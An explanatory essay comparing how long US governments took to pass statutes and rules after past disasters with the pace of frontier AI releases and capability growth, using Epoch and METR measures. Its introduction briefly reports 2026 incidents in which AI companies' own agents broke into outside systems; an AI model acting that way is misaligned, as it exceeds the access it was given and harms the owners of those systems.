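# Historical Regulatory Lags and the Pace of Frontier AI Releases

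## What is being compared: regulatory lag and the pace of frontier AI releases

Regulatory lag is the time between a harmful event and a binding government measure. After past technological disasters, it usually ran from months to years. Frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at a given moment, now replace one another every few weeks or months, and their abilities grow from one release to the next. Writers on technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the general worry that technology changes faster than the law that governs it.

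In 2026, several events tested the worry that government moves too slowly to keep up with AI. In June, a US order took Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, offline. From July on, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their own AI agents had broken into outside systems. Whether government was slow in these cases, or would be too slow in a worse one, depends on how one measures its speed and that of AI, and both can be measured in many ways.

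### The stages of a government response

A full response to a disaster has seven stages. Something harmful happens, somebody detects it, and somebody discloses it to the authorities or the public. Detection can take a while if the harm is hard to notice. The government may then issue an emergency order, the legislature may pass a statute, an agency may fill in the detail by regulation, and companies have to comply from some later date. Many responses stop partway, and a government that already holds emergency powers can use them long before any legislature votes.

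The legal instruments differ in speed and reach. An emergency order, which an official issues under an existing statutory power, immediately binds the parties it names, usually for a limited time. A similar American instrument is the "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to impose an export licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It may forbid something directly, but often it only instructs an agency to write the rules, so nobody outside government has to change anything yet.

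US agencies ordinarily write those rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone with an interest, and publish the final rule 30 days before it takes effect. An interim final rule is binding as soon as it is published, and the public can comment afterwards.

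To skip the proposal, an agency normally has to find "good cause", meaning that the usual process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, as it might be after a natural disaster. GAO reviewed major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 and found that agencies cited good cause for about 71 percent of them. The Act makes no provision for interim final rules, as *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024) points out, and agencies often never publish the final version.

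A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of end point matters. Suppose that in March 2030 criminals use an AI model called Harrier to shut down a country's payment system.

| Stage | Invented date | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful event | 4 March 2030 | 0 |
| Harrier's developer detects the misuse | 12 March 2030 | 8 days |
| The developer tells the government | 25 March 2030 | 21 days |
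| Emergency order takes Harrier offline | 28 March 2030 | 24 days |
| Statute tells a regulator to write safety rules | 15 November 2031 | 20 months |
| Regulator publishes the detailed regulation | June 2036 | 6 years |
| Last compliance deadline for existing systems | March 2040 | 10 years |

The minister could truthfully put the lag at 24 days and a critic at ten years. Newspapers would probably quote the 20 months to the statute, which is the least useful figure because no company had to do anything new on that day. The 24-day figure is slightly unfair to the minister, because the government did not know that anything had happened for 21 of those days, so a faster ministry could have saved three days at most. But the order applied to only one model from one company, and other companies carried on as before until the regulation arrived.

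Even a single stage can lack a clear start and end. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a teaching text for law students, explains that an agency spends years on studies, planning and consultation before it proposes a rule, and that opponents often go to court after it publishes the final version. Counting from the proposal to the final rule leaves out both periods. A figure for regulatory lag therefore means little without knowing which regulatory measure ended the count, and the lags after two disasters are comparable only if both counts ended at the same kind of measure.

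### How often new models appear

AI release dates are easier to find. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, keeps a table of models with their release dates and their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models, into one scale of general capability. A single benchmark cannot distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each benchmark, which gives a model's expected score at any level of the index. The shallower the curve, the wider the range of capability over which the benchmark stays informative. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can put models from different years on one scale.

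These are the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, excluding the smaller, cheaper models each company sells alongside its best one.

| Release date | Developer | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 149.8 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 |
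| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 153.8 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 156.2 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 158.6 |
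| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |

These dates give each company's release cadence, the interval between successive frontier releases. OpenAI's gaps were 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days, with a median of seven weeks. Anthropic's were 111, 73, 70, 42 and 12 days, with a median of ten weeks, and each gap was shorter than the one before. Google released its two Pro models 93 days apart and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its lighter line, 89 days later in May. Together, the three companies released a new top model about every three and a half weeks.

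The average gap between releases depends on which models are counted. Including Anthropic's mid-size Sonnet and small Haiku models shortens its average gap from about nine weeks to between five and six. Chinese developers release models at a similar pace. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-4.6, 4.7, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of seven to twelve weeks. These are open-weight models, meaning their parameters are published and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that releases across the whole industry are two to six weeks apart, which is consistent with Epoch's dates.

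GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. By Epoch's count from the early summer of 2026, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. On the invented timeline above, the same model would probably still be in the lead when the emergency order arrived, but the lead would have changed about a dozen times by the time the statute arrived.

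Some of those 17 changes of leader rest on very small margins. In June 2026 Epoch scored Claude Fable 5 at 161.00 (confidence interval about 158 to 169) and GPT-5.5 Pro, the costlier version of GPT-5.5, at 161.29 (about 158 to 170). The intervals overlap too much to say which model was better. A regulator can infer from a change of leader that several companies are close together at the front, but not that anything new has become possible.

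### How fast capability grows

For that, people usually turn to the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, with six runs for each, and fits a curve for the chance of success against task length. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the length, so one can write it as

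$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* says how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t = H* the chance is one half, and *H* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which *p* reaches 0.8, which works out as $H \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. With *β* = 1, for instance, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

People often misread time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several things they do not mean. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that. It also does not mean that the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always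 failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week, who is slower than an employee who knows the code.

With those cautions, METR's estimates show rapid growth in the time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports them as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

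The usual summary of such a series is the doubling time, the period in which the horizon doubles. Most 2026 estimates are about four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives for METR's original chart. In January 2026 METR (2026) fitted the data since 2024 and got 89 days with a new, larger set of tasks and 109 days with the old set. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 8 in one year and by 64 in two, while an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by about 17 and nearly 300. A legislature that takes two years to pass a statute would therefore face quite different technologies by the end, depending on which fit is right.

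Two independent reanalyses from the autumn of 2026 help show how reliable the fits are. In one, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped METR's assumption that the human times are exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The check did not address the possibility that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

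The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions time horizons as a unit of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. GPT-4's time horizon is 4 minutes and o1's is 40, a range that roughly matches the flat stretch, so much of the growth between them was probably easy to achieve. The doublings since then seem harder, which makes the recent trend, if anything, more impressive than the chart suggests.

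A worse problem is that the chart is unreliable at its top end. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. With so few longer tasks, the test cannot measure the strongest models precisely. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, and METR's David Rein publicly called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

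One evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, a sizeable part of a typical seven-week lead. In the summer of 2026, METR had still not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, all released in April.

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, which trains models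 by rewarding successful attempts, may be part of the reason. It works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and poorly where success is vague or slow to show.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the charts badly overstate what AI does in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which OpenAI's horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He is right that horizons are shorter in real work than on the charts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, well below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached on METR's cleaner tasks eight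 months earlier.

His case is weaker for growth at lower success rates. In March the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At a fixed success rate of about one in four, task length therefore more than doubled within seven months, by OpenAI's estimates. Which success rate matters depends on the concern. An employer who wants to hand work over to agents needs a rate of about 80% or better, but one in four may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry.

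### Why release dates and capability growth are different quantities

The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI gives 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and equates 8 points with roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The linear trend on this index is compatible with the exponential trend on METR's chart. If both hold, each additional point multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor.

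Individual releases do not follow that line closely. GPT-5.1 came out 98 days after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after its predecessor and scored almost 6 points higher, but Opus 4.7, released 70 days later, gained less than one point. A developer can split one advance into three releases or combine three advances into one, which changes the release cadence but not the final capability. A regulator can therefore use release counts to see how often there is a new product to examine, but needs the growth rates to judge how useful the last examination still is.

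The two quantities also differ because developers use their models internally, often well before any release. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The systems it examined included three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October and that the public had never used. In informal polls and interviews, which deserve some scepticism, employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

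In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi argues that data on unreleased models refute the view that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, though he considers that view reasonable for anyone who looks only at public models. The internal data raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. The confidence interval is wide enough to include both numbers, so the internal data matter more as evidence that the pace changed than for the size of the estimate. A company can also stop releasing models publicly, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November 2026, and an outsider who tracked only release dates would see the pace drop to zero whatever was happening in training.

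Few outsiders can check what happens inside AI companies. The terms of METR's access let Anthropic redact non-public information from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could speed up other AI developers.

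## How long binding rules took after past disasters

The table below measures regulatory lag after nine disasters, both to the day the US president signed a statute and to the day an agency published the main regulation in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules. All the statutes and regulations are American, even for the Bhopal disaster in India. Three of the disasters have no single date. The count for Elixir Sulfanilamide starts in mid-October 1937, when reports of deaths reached the government. For thalidomide it starts when the German maker stopped selling the drug, and for the financial crisis it starts when Lehman Brothers failed.

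| Event | First emergency act | Statute | Main regulation | Time to statute | Time to regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a poisonous medicine, autumn 1937 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seizes stocks, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | None needed; the act itself required proof of safety | 8 months | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, November 1961 | None; the drug was not on sale in the US | Kefauver-Harris Amendments, 10 October 1962 | FDA rules on drug trials, 8 January 1963 | 10 months | 13 months |
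| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 28 March 1979 | Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders similar reactors to stay shut, May 1979 | The commission's authorization act, 30 June 1980 | Emergency planning rule, 19 August 1980 | 15 months | 17 months |
| Bhopal gas leak, 3 December 1984 | None | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 17 October 1986 | Workplace rule, 24 February 1992; environmental rule, 20 June 1996 | 22 months | 7 years 3 months; 11 years 6 months |
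| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 24 March 1989 | Coast Guard closes the port of Valdez, same day | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | Double-hull rule for tankers (interim final), 12 August 1992 | 17 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) clears US airspace, same day | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, 19 November 2001 | Aviation security rules, 22 February 2002 | 2 months | 5 months |
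| Financial crisis, 15 September 2008 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans short selling of financial shares, 18 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, 21 July 2010 | Volcker rule, 31 January 2014 | 22 months | 5 years 4 months |
| Colgan Air 3407 crash, 12 February 2009 | None | Airline Safety Act, 1 August 2010 | Pilot qualification rule, 15 July 2013 | 18 months | 4 years 5 months |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash, 29 October 2018 | FAA directive to airlines, 7 November 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, 27 December 2020 | Safety management rule for manufacturers, 26 April 2024 | 26 months | 5 years 6 months |

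The median time from disaster to statute was 17 months, and from disaster to regulation about three and a half years. Agencies that already had the authority they needed took emergency action within about six weeks, and often within days. The FAA, for example, grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

Picking one main regulation takes some judgement. The Dodd-Frank Act left hundreds of rules to the regulators, including the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The lag in the Colgan row would be 18 months shorter if it ended with the rule on pilots' rest instead of the one on their qualifications. Compliance can also come long after a rule is published. The last single-hull tankers could use US waters until 2015, nearly 26 years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

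### Sulfanilamide, aviation security and Bhopal

Until 1937, patients safely took sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, as a tablet or powder. That June, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported demand in the southern states for a liquid version. The company dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold it without testing its toxicity, because the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require a test. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

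The FDA seized the remaining stock for mislabeling, because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", inspectors would have had no legal ground to seize it.

President Roosevelt signed a new statute about eight months later, the time Congress took to finish an existing bill and add one clause. According to the FDA's own history, the bill to replace the 1906 act had been in Congress for five years, and its supporters and opponents had resolved most of their arguments by 1937. The deaths got the bill moving and led Congress to add a requirement that manufacturers prove a new drug was safe before selling it. That requirement took effect on the day of signature, while most of the act took effect a year later.

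Congress moved even faster after 11 September 2001. The Senate passed an aviation security bill by 100 votes to 0 a month after the attacks. The House wanted private contractors at airport checkpoints and the Senate wanted federal employees, and the two chambers took another five weeks to agree. The act that President Bush signed on 19 November created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), gave it a year to put federal screeners in place, and ordered airports to begin checking all hold baggage within 60 days. It also allowed the TSA to issue a regulation without notice or comment whenever the agency decided that security required one immediately.

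Many of the airport security ideas adopted after the 11 September 2001 attacks were years old. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, though investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank. A presidential commission recommended tighter screening, and Congress told the FAA to certify the companies that ran the checkpoints. The FAA proposed a rule in January 2000 but had not finished it by the time of the attacks, about five years after Congress's instruction. The government then enacted a far more drastic measure within 69 days.

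On the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The company made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia, where another leak in August 1985 sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In October 1986, Congress passed a statute that required American plants to disclose which dangerous chemicals they held and local authorities to plan for a release, but did not require plants to operate more safely.

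That job fell to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Its rule on highly hazardous chemicals is one of 58 standards whose dates appear in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). OSHA publicly began work on 26 October 1986, proposed the rule on 17 July 1990 and published the final version on 24 February 1992. (GAO's chart gives the total as 4.3 years, but its own dates make it 5.3.) The lag from the leak to the rule therefore has three parts:

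| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the leak to the start of OSHA's work | 1 year 11 months |
| From the start of work to the proposed rule | 3 years 9 months |
| From the proposed rule to the final rule | 1 year 7 months |

Notice and comment, the stage people usually blame for delays, took less than a quarter of the time between the Bhopal disaster and OSHA's final rule. Bhopal was not the rule's only cause. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, and OSHA proposed its rule nine months later. In November 1990 Congress gave OSHA one year to finish and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) three years to write a companion rule to protect people living near the plants. OSHA finished three months late. The EPA finished more than two and a half years late, and plants had until June 1999 to comply with its rule.

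### How long agencies take to write rules

OSHA's chemical rule was quicker than the agency's average. GAO found that the 58 significant standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 7 years 9 months, including 3 years 3 months after the proposal. The slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. The quickest, which updated exposure limits for many chemicals, took 15 months. It is one of two standards in the set that a court or Congress later threw out entirely.

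OSHA standards take years partly because the agency needs so much proof. Courts require it to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible, industry by industry, and its staff can usually visit only workplaces whose owners agree. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Officials and experts also told GAO that the agency's priorities shift, so work on one standard stops when another becomes urgent. Standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, with no steady trend.

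Other agencies are faster. In 2009, GAO found that 16 rules from four agencies took an average of just over four years from start to finish. Rules took about one year at the SEC, three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the FDA. The FDA's rule on drug labeling for doctors took nearly 14 years. Sixteen rules are too few to rank the agencies, but GAO also noted that a rule's complexity or economic size did not explain most of the differences.

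Estimates of how long rules take in general vary with the starting point. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, counts from a rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda, as Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives an average of 2.4 years for "economically significant" rules (roughly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year) and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally wants less regulation, gives a median of 13 months. Even in Cato's data, OSHA's four rules averaged a decade from proposal to completion.

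Lawyers have long argued over whether rulemaking has become "ossified". According to the ossification thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that agencies cannot issue necessary rules in a reasonable time, and often avoid trying. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990, which came to more than 2,700 final rules.

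One study compared Interior Department rules proposed before and after the end of 1975 and found that rulemaking slowed. In the earlier period the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of the proposal and 90% within a year. In the later period it finished about 40% within 200 days and 65% within a year, and needed two years to reach 90%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and only 17 rules in the whole set took five years or longer. The authors doubt that the extra time was wasted. The average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206, and final rules began to answer the public's comments, which earlier rules had often dismissed in a sentence.

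*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It reported that its results "largely disconfirm" the thesis and that procedural constraints might even speed rules up at first. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 heads of state agencies and concluded that states also issue many rules quickly, though agency leaders may judge their own agency's speed too favorably. An earlier study by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), looked at 150 EPA rules and found hardly any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

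In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Pierce (2012) objected that the Yackees measured rulemaking time from the proposal, when much of the work is already done. He cited a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, on which the agency spent an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. He also objected that most rules are routine. He conceded that agencies can issue uncontroversial rules quickly, and limited the ossification thesis to the hundred or so rules a year with high stakes and powerful opponents.

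Pierce, who admits that he is not neutral, overstates his first objection. He applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that rules finished within two years of the proposal really took six to eight, but nobody has shown that a routine rule about a national park needs years of preparation as an air pollution rule does. GAO's data still support his basic point. OSHA spent 54 of its 93 months on work before the proposal, and for most of the 16 rules in the 2009 study, the work before the proposal took at least as long as the work after it. Pierce's second objection is stronger. Any rule that restricted frontier AI models would have high stakes and rich opponents, so the 13-month median is a poor guide to how long it would take, and OSHA's record is probably a closer one.

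### What made the fast cases fast

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the standard explanation in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three mostly separate streams: the problems that officials worry about, the proposals that specialists work on for years, and the political mood. A law becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a "policy window", a short period in which politicians are willing to act. A disaster opens the window by making a problem urgent, but specialists who only start drafting a proposal then may not finish before it closes.

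Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls a disaster a potential "focusing event" if it is sudden and rare, visibly harms a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. It also argues that such an event does little to change policy unless an organised group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers fill that role for earthquakes, bringing plans after each one, while hurricanes had much less organised support of this kind.

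Thalidomide is a good test of both ideas. The drug's effects were public knowledge in Germany in November 1961, but Washington did little for months. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced a drug bill in April 1961, mostly out of concern over prices, and a Senate committee had weakened it. On 15 July 1962, the Washington Post reported how an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill 87 days later. For most of the ten-month lag in the table, the American public did not yet know the story.

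An existing draft seems to save time when the main parties have already settled their disputes over it. Congress had considered bills on oil spill liability since the mid-1970s, but the two chambers repeatedly disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. That dispute was still unresolved when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the Oil Pollution Act took 17 months. The FAA proposed new limits on pilots' working hours in 1995, shelved them after airlines and unions objected, and had to start again after the Colgan crash. In contrast, most of the disputes over the food and drug bill had been settled by 1937.

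The 2001 act does not fit this pattern neatly, because Congress had no finished bill and still needed only 69 days. The shock was enormous, the two parties agreed on nearly everything, and the airlines badly wanted passengers back. An event on that scale can make up for a missing draft, but relying on that would be risky.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and others, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, which differ widely between countries and industries. For example, less than four months after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Germany's parliament voted to close all the country's reactors. This was largely a return to an old plan, since parliament had passed a phase-out law in 2002 and had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010. In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare better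 for extreme events, but it did not publish a general rule on the subject until August 2019, more than eight years after the accident.

The wording of the statute also affects the lag, especially its second half. The sulfanilamide clause bound companies directly, so nobody had to wait for a regulation. Where a statute leaves the detail to an agency, a deadline helps. GAO found that Congress or a court had set a timetable for 9 of OSHA's 58 standards. Those nine took about 55 months on average, and the other 49 work out at around 100 months. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also excused OSHA from some procedures, such as the comment period. Part of this large gap may exist because Congress sets deadlines for rules it already cares about.

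New legal duties can also lead an agency to propose more rules. In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a coal mine safety act 13 months later. Yackee and Yackee found that the Bureau of Mines, which had usually proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 11, 21 and 12 in the next three years.

Rules can take years even when an agency faces few procedural requirements. Pierce describes the Steamboat Safety Act of 1852, which Congress passed because boilers kept exploding and killing passengers. The act created a board of inspectors that could make rules and license operators. The board had to give reasons for its decisions but otherwise chose its own procedures, and no court could review what it did. Within five years, it had taken all the steps needed to reduce the explosions. Pierce considers this a success, and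 it was one compared with OSHA, but five years is longer than the typical wait for a regulation in the table.

### Disasters that led to no rule

All nine disasters in the table led to a statute, which is partly why people remember them as regulatory stories. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, points out that scholars of regulation commonly say new statutes follow crises. Someone who traces statutes back to their origins will usually find a crisis, but measuring how often crises lead to statutes would require a list of disasters that includes those that did not lead to one.

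Fine particles of sugar, metal or plastic can explode when they hang in the air. After several fatal dust explosions in 2003, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged OSHA in 2006 to write a rule on combustible dust. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, and killed 14 workers. Iron dust killed five more at another plant in 2011. In testimony to the Senate HELP Committee in 2012, a witness called the lack of a rule nearly six years after the board's warning "a national embarrassment". OSHA dropped the rule from its agenda in 2017.

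A table of lags leaves out the dust explosions and the FAA's checkpoint rule after TWA Flight 800 because those lags have no end date. This makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Adding two disasters without a rule to the nine above would raise the median time to a regulation from three years five months to four years five months, because a rule that never came is counted as a longer lag than any of the others.

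The studies of rulemaking have a milder version of this problem. GAO averaged only finished standards, so it left out the silica dust rule that OSHA had started in 1997 and was still working on. Yackee and Yackee left out proposals that the Interior Department never completed, about one in nine. Their method, which doctors use to estimate survival times, can include unfinished proposals if the date each was abandoned is known, but agencies seldom announce that date. They also could not count rules that officials wanted but never proposed because they saw no chance of success.

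The choice of cases can also make the lags look too long. The table leaves out harms that an agency dealt with quickly under powers it already had, without Congress needing to act. The FAA, for example, regularly issues binding directives on faulty aircraft parts. The table also leaves out rules that came before any disaster, such as the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. A fair average over all harmful events would have to include both, and nobody seems to have calculated one. The nine cases are therefore better evidence of how long a government takes to build a new regime after a famous catastrophe than of how long it takes to respond to harm in general.

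## The argument that these lags are too long for frontier AI

After the nine American disasters, the median wait was 17 months for a statute and about three and a half years for a regulation. An oil tanker is much the same machine three and a half years later, but a frontier AI model is not. The argument that government is too slow for AI starts from that difference and runs roughly like this:

1. Binding rules usually follow a harmful event by months or years.
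2. The leading AI model changes every few weeks, and the abilities of the best models grow several-fold within a year.
3. A rule that responds to one generation of models will therefore take effect on a different technology from the one that did the harm.
4. Some harms that later models could do would be too large, or too hard to undo, for anyone to accept them as the price of learning what the rule should contain.
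5. So a government that waits for harm before it starts on the rules will sometimes finish too late.

No single author sets it out in quite this form, and the people who defend parts of it disagree about the rest.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is the writer most closely associated with the pacing problem, which he described in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the speed of technology outpacing "the speed of governance and regulation". The idea is older than modern AI. The essays in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) mostly concern nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics and computing. Andrew Askland complained in the introduction that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that has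 already moved on.

In his own chapter, Marchant argues that legislators tend to write rules as if nothing will change. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it scaled the duties of polluted areas to how far they exceeded the ozone limit, then 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the EPA to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the EPA changed both the number and the averaging period, and the scale no longer made sense. An outdated rule in food law lasted longer. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, but the courts would not let agencies excuse trivial risks, and Congress did not loosen the ban until 1996.

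Marchant also argued that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. The evidence on rulemaking is too mixed to support that as a general claim, but the argument about AI does not depend on it, because a government that works as fast as it did in 1938 still falls behind if the technology speeds up.

AI moves much faster than most of the technologies Marchant had in mind. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months, and around the year 2000, scientific citations on nanotechnology doubled about every 2.4 years. Something that doubles every two years grows by about 60% in 17 months. Most estimates put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at about four months.

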